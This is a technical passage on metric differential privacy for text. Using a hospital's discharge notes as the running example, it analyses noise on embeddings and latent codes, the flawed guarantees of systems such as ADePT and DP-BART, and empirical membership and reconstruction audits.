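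If the referee draws the substitute at random, the limit depends on how many other notes are close to the target. For each possible substitute, the probability of a false accusation is at least e^(−εd) times the true-positive rate. Averaging over the substitutes gives

TPR ≤ FPR / (average of e^(−εd))

If half of the other notes are 5 units from a routine pneumonia note and half are 20 units away, an attack at ε = 0.2 and a 1% false-positive rate can detect at most 5.2% of such notes. If every other note is 20 units from the ferry pilot's, the limit is 55%. The patient with the unusual story has a weaker guarantee, even though the mechanism and ε are the same for both patients.

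Adding or removing a note causes a different problem, since a missing note has no embedding and so no distance from any other note. For databases with absent people, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues treat absence as an extra value whose distance from every real value is the largest distance between any two real values. In a space 20 units across, the privacy bound for removing the ferry pilot's note is then 20ε. They also permit infinite distances, but an infinite distance places no limit on what an attacker can learn. Whichever convention the hospital picks, the mechanism has to implement it. If the hospital publishes one noisy text per patient, an attacker who knows how many other patients there are can count the texts to learn whether the pilot's note was included. To hide an absence, the hospital would have to publish a noisy dummy text in place of the missing one.

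### The three guarantees side by side

The table compares central and local differential privacy with metric privacy applied to each record. In all three columns, δ is zero and, unless otherwise noted, neighbouring datasets differ by a substitution.

| | Central DP | Local DP | Metric privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds the noise | Trusted holder of all the records | Holder of each record | Holder of each record |
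| Limit for replacing one record | ε | ε | ε × distance |
| Further computation on the output | Free | Free | Free |
| k releases from the same record | kε | kε | kε × distance |
| Replacing k records | kε | kε | ε × sum of the k distances |
| Ceiling on the membership AUC | Same for everyone | Same for everyone | Rises with distance from the substitute |
| Adding or removing a record | At most ε | At most ε, with a dummy in place of the missing record | No limit until someone defines a distance |

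The entry for adding or removing a record under central differential privacy assumes that the mechanism allows an empty record as a substitute.

### A code of 128 numbers

Suppose an encoder turns each discharge note into a latent code of 128 numbers, and no two codes are more than 20 units apart. A hospital adds Laplace noise with ε = 10 per unit, so the noise has a mean length of 128/10 = 12.8 units. That is more than half the maximum distance between codes, so it seems likely to blur the notes together.

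The noise does not hide which note was encoded, because it spreads over 128 perpendicular directions and an attacker needs only one of them. To decide which of two notes produced a noisy code, the attacker measures its position along the line between the two original codes. Each direction receives 1/128 of the noise's squared length on average, and Asghar and colleagues prove that the variance along any line is (n + 1)/ε². With n = 128 and ε = 10, the variance is 1.29 and the standard deviation is about 1.1 units. If the codes are 20 units apart, the attacker guesses wrong only when the noise pushes the code more than 10 units toward the other one, which is almost nine standard deviations. The formal limit is equally uninformative, since an ε of 10 per unit over a distance of 20 units gives ε = 200 for this pair.

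The attacker does not need to know the substitute. A noisy version of the ferry pilot's code is 13 units from her original code, give or take one. A noisy version of a code 20 units from hers is about 24 units from her original code. If her note is far from all the others and the hospital publishes the noisy codes, the attacker can look for one about 13 units from her original code.

For notes that are close together, the formal limit overstates the risk. At a distance of one unit, the limit is ε = 10, which permits an AUC of 0.99995, but the best attack reaches only about 0.73 because one unit is less than one standard deviation of the noise. At a 1% false-positive rate, this attack identifies about 7% of members at one unit, 29% at two and 88% at four. The mechanism hides small differences, as intended, but the protection is gone well before the distance reaches 20.

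The hospital could instead demand ε = 1 for any two notes. The greatest distance between two codes is 20 units, so this requires ε = 0.05 per unit, and the mean length of the noise rises to 128/0.05 = 2,560 units. This is 128 times the greatest distance, so the decoder receives practically the same random input whatever the note said, and the text is lost. Gaussian noise, which allows a small δ, can be smaller. At δ = 0.00001 it needs a standard deviation of about 75 for each number and a total length of about 840 units, which still destroys the text.

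Central differential privacy avoids this by adding noise to a summary. Replacing one note among 10,000 moves the mean of their codes by at most 20/10,000 = 0.002 units. Laplace noise that gives ε = 1 over this distance has a mean length of 128 × 0.002 = 0.26 units.

| What receives the noise | ε per unit | Mean length of noise | Standard deviation along a line | ε for replacing any note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
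| Each code | 10 | 12.8 | 1.1 | 200 |
| Each code | 0.05 | 2,560 | 227 | 1 |
| Mean of 10,000 codes | 500 | 0.26 | 0.023 | 1 |

The noise in the second and third rows differs by a factor of 10,000, the number of notes. The mean is much less informative than 10,000 separate codes, so a generator needs other ways to produce variety, such as the many cluster centres in guided diffusion. The clusters have to be large, however, because with only 100 codes in an average, the noise would be 25.6 units long, more than the greatest distance between any two notes.

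### When nearness is the right unit

Defenders of metric privacy can reply that a uniform guarantee protects information that nobody asked to hide. They have a good case for locations and for dates. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues imagine a social network that wants to publish the earliest registration date among some of its users. The date itself is not sensitive, but an exact one could identify a user. Dates span about 5,000 days, so one user could change the answer by that much. At ε = 0.1, ordinary Laplace noise would move the answer by 50,000 days on average, ten times the range. If the network needs that level of protection only between dates up to five days apart, the average error falls to 50 days.

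Similarly, electricity meter readings taken every few seconds can reveal which film a household is watching. Adding modest noise to each reading can blur the pattern while still letting the supplier learn roughly how much power the household uses.

Metric privacy can also be stronger than ordinary differential privacy. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues scale the distance between two values so that the largest possible distance is 1. The privacy loss from replacing one record is then at most ε, so the mechanism satisfies ordinary differential privacy, and it protects small changes to a record more strongly. For sums and averages, this requires no more noise than the ordinary guarantee.

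The same reasoning applies to any space of limited size. If no two inputs are more than D apart, ε·d is at most ε·D, so metric privacy gives local differential privacy with parameter ε·D. For example, *STAMP* (Tian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) separates the direction of a word's embedding from its length and adds noise to the direction. Directions are points on a sphere of radius 1, where no two points are more than 2 apart, so a guarantee of ε per unit of distance for the direction is a local guarantee of at most 2ε. This guarantee does not cover the embedding's length if the length also depends on the word and is released unchanged.

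The conversion is valid, but its guarantee is useless when the resulting ε is large. At ε = 10 per unit, for example, the 128-number codes satisfy local differential privacy with ε = 200. Asghar and colleagues note that scaling the noise to the largest distance would restore ordinary differential privacy, but that the text systems they review do not do this. The stated reason is that only nearby words need to be hard to tell apart.

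Whether this reason is sound depends on the secret. Distance on a map measures what the person wants to blur, but distance in an embedding space measures similarity of meaning. Tian and colleagues give the example that "doctor" should be harder to tell from "physician" than from "banana". This helps if the secret is a writer's choice of words, since a synonym can replace the original with little change in meaning. It helps much less if the secret is a diagnosis, because protecting the patient requires alternatives with a different meaning. For membership, the secret is whether the corpus contains the patient's note or somebody else's, and somebody else's note may be anywhere in the space.

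Even for locations, closeness is an incomplete guide to privacy. Andrés and colleagues describe an attacker who knows that a person is at some airport but not which one. Any useful answer to a query about nearby restaurants reveals the city, and therefore the airport. The candidate airports are few and far apart, and metric privacy isn't designed to hide which of them is correct. An attacker with a shortlist of patients is in the same position if the patients' notes differ widely.

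Another objection is that one distance metric may not suit every place. *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati, 2015) criticises the standard location mechanism for adding the same amount of noise everywhere, and proposes metrics that adapt to the surroundings. Two kilometres of noise hides a person among thousands in central Paris but perhaps among three farms in the countryside. A text system could in principle adapt its metric for unusual notes, but it would have to add more noise to the notes whose content is hardest to replace.

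### Many noisy words about one person

A guarantee for each word can give a false impression of how much an attacker learns from a whole text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)*, propose measuring the change in the attacker's beliefs directly. Let y be everything the attacker sees. For two candidates x and x′ for a hidden word, the leakage is

mPL = (1/d(x, x′)) · | ln(Pr[x | y] / Pr[x′ | y]) − ln(Pr[x] / Pr[x′]) |

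The leakage is the change in the log-odds between two candidates, x and x′, divided by their distance. If y is the noisy version of a single word, Bayes' rule makes the change in log-odds equal to the log of Pr[y | x]/Pr[y | x′]. Keeping the leakage at or below ε for every pair and every output is therefore equivalent to metric privacy. The equivalence also holds for several words if they are statistically independent, but words in a sentence are not independent.

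Their example has two hidden values, each with two equally likely options at distance 1. The values differ 98% of the time. In a discharge note, they could be the fields that name the inflamed lung and the clear one. The mechanism reports each value correctly with probability 0.72. An attacker who sees only "left" for the inflamed lung becomes 72% sure that the left lung is inflamed, and the leakage is 0.944, within the limit of ε = 1. If the attacker also sees "right" for the clear lung, that confidence rises to 86% and the leakage to 1.846.

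The 1.846 in this example is within the metric privacy guarantee, because two outputs at ε = 1 compose to a total of 2. Andrés and colleagues had explained that n noisy locations have a total of nε because the locations may be correlated. In the extreme case, all the locations are the same place, and each output gives more information about it. It is therefore a mistake to quote the ε of a single word as if it covered the whole note.

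Dividing leakage by distance can also give a figure larger than ε times the number of words. Suppose the names of two neighbouring villages have embeddings 0.1 units apart. Everyone in one village works on the ferries and everyone in the other at a quarry, and the words for these jobs are 5 units apart. Releasing noisy versions of both the village and the job can shift the log-odds between the villages by up to 5.1ε. Dividing that by the 0.1 units between the village names gives up to 51ε from only two words. Adding the two distances gives the correct total of 5.1ε, but a reader who looked only at the village names would expect the villages to be almost impossible to tell apart.

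Chen and colleagues measured how much information leaks in practice from a mechanism that replaces each sensitive word with one from a list, choosing nearby words with higher probability. They trained three kinds of neural network to reconstruct the original words from the noisy ones, using news articles, film reviews and product reviews. With ε between 2.4 and 2.6, the estimated leakage exceeded ε in 8.5% to 21.8% of the cases they sampled. They then repeatedly trained an attacker, measured the leakage and adjusted the noise. This lowered the share of cases above ε in every test, by 4.1 percentage points on average, but 6% to 15% of cases still exceeded it.

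These percentages are rough. Each network outputs a single guessed vector, and Chen and colleagues convert its distance from every candidate word into a probability, using a formula with an adjustable sharpness. A different sharpness could change the percentages, and a stronger attacker could find more leakage. The adjusted mechanism can only lower the original's ε, so at least part of its advantage comes from adding more noise.

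Their relaxed guarantee is weaker than it first appears. It allows the leakage to exceed ε for a certain share of randomly chosen pairs of words and outputs. A share of 6% is far above any acceptable δ, and the violations may concentrate on a few people. The audit's confidence guarantee covers only sampling error against one particular attacker. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the audit depends on the attacker and that they have no general composition rule for repeated releases.

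The alternative is to give each person a fixed total and divide it among all the words about them. Chen and colleagues agree that this works when the data holder knows which records belong to whom, but many text collections have no reliable identifiers, and linking records to people can be part of the attack. This is less of a problem for a hospital, which already files its notes by patient. It could calculate a valid limit for the ferry pilot by adding up ε times distance over every word in her four summaries. But those summaries contain thousands of words, and keeping the limit near 1 would require so much noise per word that hardly any would keep its meaning.

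## Noise on word embeddings and latent codes in practice

Systems that replace words one at a time use much less noise than a useful limit for a whole note would require. Arnold (2025), in *Inspecting the Representation Manifold of Differentially-Private Text*, gives about 10 as the recommended ε per word for the standard method, which works like this:

1. Look up the word's embedding in a public table.
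2. Add multidimensional Laplace noise to the embedding.
3. Publish the word whose embedding is nearest to the noisy vector, since the vector itself almost never matches a word exactly.

Asghar and colleagues applied the method at ε = 10, with 100-dimensional word embeddings, to a short text about a patient named Maria Gonzalez, who has depression. "Gonzalez" became "carvalho" and "depression" became "evanston", but "Maria", "patient", "medication" and "therapy" did not change. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repair the grammar, it wrote a fluent sentence in which Evanston was the place of the diagnosis. The repaired text no longer names the illness, which a medical researcher would need, but still shows that a woman called Maria is in therapy.

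### The same word or an unrelated one

Adding noise to a word's embedding rarely produces a close word. Asghar and colleagues tested this on 5,000 random words over a wide range of ε, counting the hundred nearest words as close, and found that close words were rare at every setting. With a lot of noise the output was almost always a distant word, with little noise it was almost always the original, and in between it was a mixture of the two. Laplace noise on ordinary numbers does produce close values. At ε above 1, noisy versions of the number 400,000 almost always land on the number itself or within 100 of it. The equivalent for words would be to output the original most often and its synonyms next most often.

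They compare this to publishing people's home states after adding noise to their locations. Someone in Kansas often ends up in a neighbouring state, but someone in Hawaii ends up in the Pacific, where the nearest state is still Hawaii, so the published state is correct. Only far more noise could change it, and the new answer would then be a state thousands of kilometres away. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every word is similarly far from its neighbours.

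Noise can replace a word with a distant one because distant words are so numerous. In the 100-dimensional version of GloVe, a public table of vectors for 400,000 words, a word's nearest neighbour is on average 2.8 units away. For this neighbour to become a better match than the original, the noise must move the vector more than half that distance towards it. At ε = 10, the noise along any one line has a standard deviation of about 1 unit, so the original stays closer to the noisy vector than its nearest neighbour does about 92% of the time. But the nearest neighbour is closer to the noisy vector than the second nearest only 56% of the time, and closer than the 101st nearest only 73% of the time. Once the original is no longer the best match, a close word is therefore only slightly more likely to replace it than any given distant word, and distant words outnumber close ones by about 4,000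 to one. A word six units away is a better match than the original less than 0.2% of the time, but if most of the vocabulary is about that far away, several hundred words will be better matches in an average draw.

Asghar and colleagues blame the search for the nearest word for the scarcity of close words, but their results suggest the distances matter more. They also tested a method that skips the search and draws a word at random, with probability proportional to e^(−εd/2), where d is its distance from the original. Close words were again almost absent. Suppose 100 words are 6 units from the original and 400,000 words are 8 units away. At ε = 3.2, the original has a weight of 1, the close words have a combined weight of 0.007 and the distant words have a combined weight of 1.1. The method publishes the original 47% of the time, a distant word 52% of the time and a close word 0.3% of the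 time.

### A repair based on rank

Asghar and colleagues' fix adds a step after the search for x*, the word nearest to the noisy vector. This step ranks the vocabulary by distance from x*, with x* itself at rank 0, and publishes the word at rank i with probability proportional to e^(−cεi). For 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings, they set c to 0.04. At ε = 20, this keeps x* 55% of the time and picks its nearest neighbour 25% of the time.

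Because the ranking starts from x* rather than the original word, the fix is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Rank could not replace distance in the definition of metric privacy because it is not symmetric. For example, the city nearest to a remote village may be closer to a hundred other places than to that village.

With the fix, the output has a more balanced mix of the original word, close words and distant words as ε changes. The fix helps mainly when the noise left the original word unchanged, since the neighbours of an unrelated word are usually unrelated too. The constant c also has to be found by trial and error for each vocabulary. Close substitutes improve readability more than they protect privacy. Someone who reads "anxiety" in place of "depression" still learns what kind of illness the patient has, and a discharge note contains thousands of such hints.

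Replacing each word separately also damages the grammar. Arnold measured the damage with intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how a text's word vectors spread out. Human paraphrasing changed it by about 0.12, and word replacement changed it more than any of the three language-model rewriters did. In an example at ε = 25, "deliberately distorting his evidence" became "deliberately discolored muse evidence", but the name of the man in the sentence, Amrozi, remained.

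### Noise on the code of a whole text

Adding noise to the latent code of a whole text, then decoding the result, avoids this word-by-word damage. The privacy guarantee depends on whether the method first limits the length (norm) of the code. Without a limit, two codes can be any distance apart, and Laplace noise gives only metric privacy. If the method shortens every code longer than C to length C, no two codes are more than 2C apart, and noise scaled to that distance gives ordinary local differential privacy. ADePT and DP-BART both set such a limit and claim ordinary local differential privacy.

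Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy (2021) designed *ADePT* for short requests to voice assistants and booking services. In one example, a question about flights from Boston to San Francisco on 1 January 1992 became one about Thursday flights from Dallas to San Francisco. They put a label for its purpose, such as buying a ticket, in front of each request before encoding it. The decoder then writes a new label along with the new sentence, which makes the two more likely to match in the data used to train a classifier.

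### Two failures of proof

ADePT's published privacy guarantee was false because the noise was too small for the stated ε. Krishna and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of each latent code to C, then added independent Laplace noise with scale 2C/ε to each of its n numbers. The scale of Laplace noise must be based on the largest possible L1 distance between two codes, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. They took this distance to be 2C, which is the largest Euclidean distance, but it can be as large as 2C√n.

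For example, suppose C = 1 and the two codes are (½, ½, ½, ½) and (−½, −½, −½, −½). Both have length 1, and the straight-line distance between them is 2. Each of the four numbers differs by 1, so the differences add up to 4. Dividing 4 by the noise scale of 2/ε gives a privacy loss of up to 2ε, twice the bound in the proof. With 1,024 numbers, the loss can be 32ε.

Ivan Habernal showed in 2021 that the noise was too small for the claimed guarantee. *DP-Rewrite* (Igamberdiev, Arnold and Habernal, 2022) reports that he suggested limiting the sum of the absolute values in the code instead of its Euclidean length. This makes the proof valid but weakens the signal. For example, a code of 1,024 equal numbers must shrink to 1/32 of its former length before receiving the same noise.

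Krishna and colleagues had also tested ADePT with a membership attack, which did not reveal the mistake. They trained classifiers on the rewritten sentences and used each classifier's five highest scores to try to infer whether its training data included a rewrite of a given original sentence. At similar classifier accuracy, the attacker's AUC was generally lower for ADePT than for a word-replacement method. Because the attack used classifier scores rather than the noisy codes themselves, it could easily succeed less often than the true limit allows, so it could not check whether the stated limit was correct.

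Habernal reported another failure in 2022 in *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning*. The trick lets developers train a network that contains a random step. Software draws standard random numbers separately and uses a formula to convert them into the required noise, so that training can adjust the rest of the network. The privacy guarantee depends on the formula producing exactly the right distribution. If an error in the formula made the noise always positive, a noisy number below a candidate's true number would rule that candidate out, and no finite ε would hold.

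Igamberdiev and Habernal's DP-BART avoids ADePT's mistake by limiting the straight-line length of the code and adding Gaussian noise, whose privacy proof also uses straight-line distance. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes, 2025) describes DP-BART's guarantee as (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any two documents. But Arnold lists its recommended ε as about 1,000, and at that value the guarantee does not rule out any attack. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) shows DP-BART returning an empty text at ε = 10, where the guarantee is already weak.

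### NVDP and a guarantee measured on test data

*Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (El Zein and Henderson, 2026) describes NVDP, a system for sharing noisy vectors instead of text. NVDP starts from BERT, which produces one vector per token. An added layer converts each vector into a mean, a variance and a number that controls its weight, then draws a noisy vector and weight from them. Training penalises the layer for passing on information and rewards it for accuracy on a chosen task, so it learns to add more noise where doing so harms accuracy less. El Zein and Henderson also removed a connection that would have let the original vectors bypass the noise.

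On a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, NVDP reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for an ordinary BERT model with standard safeguards against overfitting. The vectors are therefore useful for the task that shaped the noise, but a hospital that wants to share notes for purposes it cannot foresee has no task to shape the noise around.

El Zein and Henderson frame the system as local differential privacy and treat any two texts as neighbours. Their main figure is the largest Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two output distributions are, across all pairs of texts in the test set. It was 0.34 for the sentence task. This value is not a limit for every possible pair, so it proves neither local differential privacy nor metric privacy. An unusual discharge note could be further from the others than anything in the test set.

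The 0.34 is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. It uses Rényi divergence at order 1.1, and an order that low gives little weight to rare outputs that reveal a lot. Even if 0.34 were a valid limit for all texts, the standard conversion to ordinary differential privacy would give an ε of about 115 at δ = 0.00001. Higher orders might give a lower ε. El Zein and Henderson also report an ε of 10.70 under Bayesian differential privacy, which compares a text with others drawn from the same source instead of with the worst alternative. That figure describes the risk to typical texts and is a poor guide to the risk to the ferry pilot's.

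### An encoder trained on the private text

The correct amount of noise protects the text that passes through the encoder, but not the text used to train the encoder and decoder. Krishna and colleagues trained ADePT without noise on the sentences it was meant to protect. Igamberdiev and colleagues rebuilt it with the corrected limit on the latent code to test whether training on those sentences mattered.

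They trained one copy of ADePT on Snips, a collection of requests to a voice assistant, many of them about music, and another on ATIS, a collection of questions about flights. They then had both copies rewrite Snips and trained a classifier on each rewritten version. The table shows each classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the original Snips requests scored 0.95.

| ε | ADePT trained on Snips | ADePT trained on ATIS |
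|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

ADePT's good results therefore depended on training it on the text it was rewriting. The scores alone do not prove a leak, since a model that has only processed flight questions might be bad at writing about music. The rewritten sentences are better evidence. At ε = 1,000, the copy trained on flights turned a request to play an album into a question about how many people fly on a turboprop. The new sentence had nothing in common with the request but was almost identical to one in the flight collection. The decoder had reproduced someone else's training text, which the noise on the request did not protect.

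A hospital can avoid this leak by training the encoder and decoder on public text, as Li and colleagues did when they retested ADePT, or by training them with DP-SGD. NVDP needs the same precaution because its noise layer is trained on task data without DP-SGD, so the noise it adds to newly shared texts does not protect the people whose texts were used to train the layer.

### A distance that nobody chose for privacy

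A learned distance may not match what a patient wants to hide, because developers train encoders so that a decoder can rebuild the text. If an encoder happens to place two diagnoses far apart, the privacy guarantee for the diagnosis is unintentionally weak.

Training can weaken the protection without changing ε. If developers add a fixed amount of noise to the codes while they train an encoder and decoder, the network can reduce its errors by spreading the codes further apart, so that the same noise makes fewer of them hard to tell apart. The guarantee for two texts depends on ε times the distance between their codes, so it weakens as that distance grows. Limiting each code's length to C keeps the distance to at most 2C, which is useful even in a system that claims only metric privacy.

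Meisenbacher and colleagues keep the distance measure the same but vary the noise from word to word. They score each word's sensitivity and divide a fixed total ε for the document so that words with higher scores get a smaller ε, and so more noise. The score is the average of five measures, including how much information the word carries, whether it is part of a name, and how much the sentence changes without it. For the same total, this generally made the text more resistant to attack than an even split did, but nearly always made it less useful and less coherent.

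The scores are only a rough guide to what a patient would want to hide. One of the five scores depends on the word's part of speech, with weights based on how common each part of speech is on Twitter. Verbs get 15, nouns 14 and numbers 2, although an age or a date in a discharge note may identify the patient better than any verb. The scores also complicate the proof, because the software computes them from the private text. Adding up the words' ε values gives a valid total if the software sets those values in advance or bases them on outputs it has already protected. If the values depend on the private words, the noise levels differ between two neighbouring texts, and the simple sum does not prove a guarantee for the document.

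### Isolated texts

Metric privacy gives the weakest protection to a note far from all the others, as the example with 128-number codes showed for the ferry pilot. On a map, designers can add more noise where few people live. Asghar and colleagues explain that this is hard to do for text because a designer would first have to measure how crowded each part of the embedding space is. Cutting each of 300 dimensions in half produces 2³⁰⁰ cells, about 2 followed by ninety zeros. Nearly every cell would be empty, so counting the words in each cell would not show how isolated a word is.

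Scaling the noise to the largest possible distance would protect isolated notes as well as the others, but at a small ε it would destroy the text of every note.

### One output for each input

Word replacement and systems that decode noisy codes both publish one output for every input. If a hospital publishes an altered copy of each note this way, an attacker who has the ferry pilot's original can look for the output most like it and read whatever that output adds. A generator trained with DP-SGD doesn't link outputs to individual inputs in this way, since none of the notes it produces is a version of hers.

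Shuffling the outputs removes any clue in their order, but an output unlike the rest can still be linked to its source record. Asghar and colleagues describe a study of shuffled data under metric privacy in which isolated records still stood out despite the noise. Repeated releases make the link easier to find. If the hospital makes four noisy versions of the same code for four research groups, anyone who obtains all of them can average them and halve the noise.

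### Which text went in?

Li and colleagues measured this link directly in six rewriting systems. In each trial, they chose two texts that differed strongly in meaning, gave one of them at random to the system, and had an attacker guess from the output which one it was. One attacker was a language model, Qwen3-8B, and another compared embeddings. They repeated this 10,000 times per setting and converted the success rate p into an empirical ε:

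ε = ln(p / (1 − p))

They used a cautious estimate of p that allows for chance, and the formula subtracts a small correction when the guarantee includes a δ. Guessing at random gives zero, and a success rate of 73% gives 1. Even 10,000 correct guesses out of 10,000 give only 7.54, because a finite number of trials cannot rule out an occasional error.

The same stated ε meant very different levels of privacy in different systems. At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt, which paraphrases text with a language model, returned a customer review word for word, while DP-BART replaced it with an unrelated line beginning "Quote from Boiler Room". DP-Prompt's ε applies to each token, however, so the total for a sentence of twenty tokens is 20,000. Across four datasets, the empirical ε for text from ADePT and DP-BART stayed close to zero, even at stated values of 1,000 and above, while most of the systems that work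 token by token had far higher values.

But when Li and colleagues gave the attacker the noisy codes inside ADePT and DP-BART instead of the decoded text, the attacker's success rose steadily with ε and came close to the maximum. The decoder, rather than the noise, was removing the information. The codes and the text have the same formal guarantee, but a hospital that published the codes would expose far more than one that published only the text.

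Privacy that depends on a decoder's failures is also unreliable. When ε rose from 1,000 to 2,500, DP-BART's text became less useful and harder to trace, although less noise should have made tracing easier. Li and colleagues think the decoder falls back on memorised phrases when the code contains so little noise. Three attempts to rewrite one product review at ε = 2,500 produced an anecdote about a friend called Nathan, a standard notice from a news transcript and a remark about atheism. A better decoder might preserve more of the meaning and make the source easier to identify at the same ε.

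The two attacks also relied on different cues. One system turned a request for flights from Indianapolis to Seattle into "moving from india to salt washing". The language model identified the source from the remaining fragments of the place names, while the embedding attack chose the wrong text. An auditor using only the embedding attack would have counted this output as safe.

This test resembles the membership game with a corpus of one note, in which the referee uses either the target or a substitute. It is easier for the attacker than the game with a full corpus, because the attacker knows which output to examine. The empirical ε is an average over many pairs of texts, so a system could score close to zero and still expose a few unusual texts.

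### Angular noise and the choice of attack

In *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) asked which attacks are suitable for comparing privacy methods. Their method applies metric privacy during training. It scales each example's gradient to length 1 and replaces it with a random direction, with directions closer to the original more likely to be chosen. The smaller the angle between two gradients, the harder they are to tell apart afterwards. Unlike the systems above, which release text or codes, this method protects the training of a model.

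The first experiments tested several attacks on models trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. The table shows results for BERT, fine-tuned to recognise grammatical sentences. The membership attack used ten reference models. Decepticons and LAMP try to reconstruct a sentence from its gradient. Their scores measure how much of the original word sequence they recover, with 1 meaning all of it.

| ε | Membership AUC | Decepticons | LAMP |
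|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.527 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.503 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.493 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.495 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.488 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.494 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The membership attack performs near chance at every noise level, so its results cannot be used to tell the levels apart. Among the reconstruction attacks, LAMP becomes steadily less effective as the noise grows, and Decepticons fails almost as soon as any noise is added. Faustini and colleagues conclude that membership attacks help little in calibrating privacy and that reconstruction attacks are more useful.

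Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, but those models revealed little about membership even without noise. The researchers trained only about 592,000 of BERT's 108 million weights and 3,072 of GPT-2's 124 million. Even when they encouraged overfitting, the highest AUC from attacks with shadow or reference models was 0.61, for GPT-2 without noise. A generator fine-tuned more fully on a small corpus can leak much more, as the audits of synthetic text showed. Reconstruction attacks also require gradients. Institutions exchange these when they train a model together, but a hospital publishing text never releases them.

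Faustini and colleagues then used the reconstruction attacks to compare angular noise with Gaussian noise at similar accuracy. Against Decepticons, angular noise did better for BERT on two collections of short sentences, and Gaussian noise did better on film reviews. Against LAMP, neither was clearly better overall. They did not run the membership attacks on models trained with angular noise.

They also derive an ordinary ε from the angular guarantee, since the angle between two directions has a maximum. The proof assumes that the batches of training examples do not overlap, which can hold for a single pass through the data. The experiments used between 3 and 30 passes, so by simple composition the total ε is 3 to 30 times the single-pass value.

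### A missing audit

None of the works cited here reports a membership audit of latent codes released under metric privacy, or of text decoded from them. The attack on ADePT targeted classifiers trained on the output of a system that claimed ordinary differential privacy. For latent codes and text released under metric privacy, the only evidence about membership is the formal limit, which rises with distance, and calculations such as the one for 128-number codes.

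Such an audit would take fairly little computing time. When each note receives its own noise and the encoder has trained only on public text, changing the ferry pilot's note does not affect the other outputs. An auditor can therefore rerun that one note thousands of times without regenerating the rest of the release. Li and colleagues completed 10,000 trials for each system within an hour on a single graphics processor, while Sun and colleagues needed more than a day to produce 100 releases from a centrally trained generator. The hospital could use repeated trials on the ferry pilot's note to estimate his or her exposure before publishing anything.
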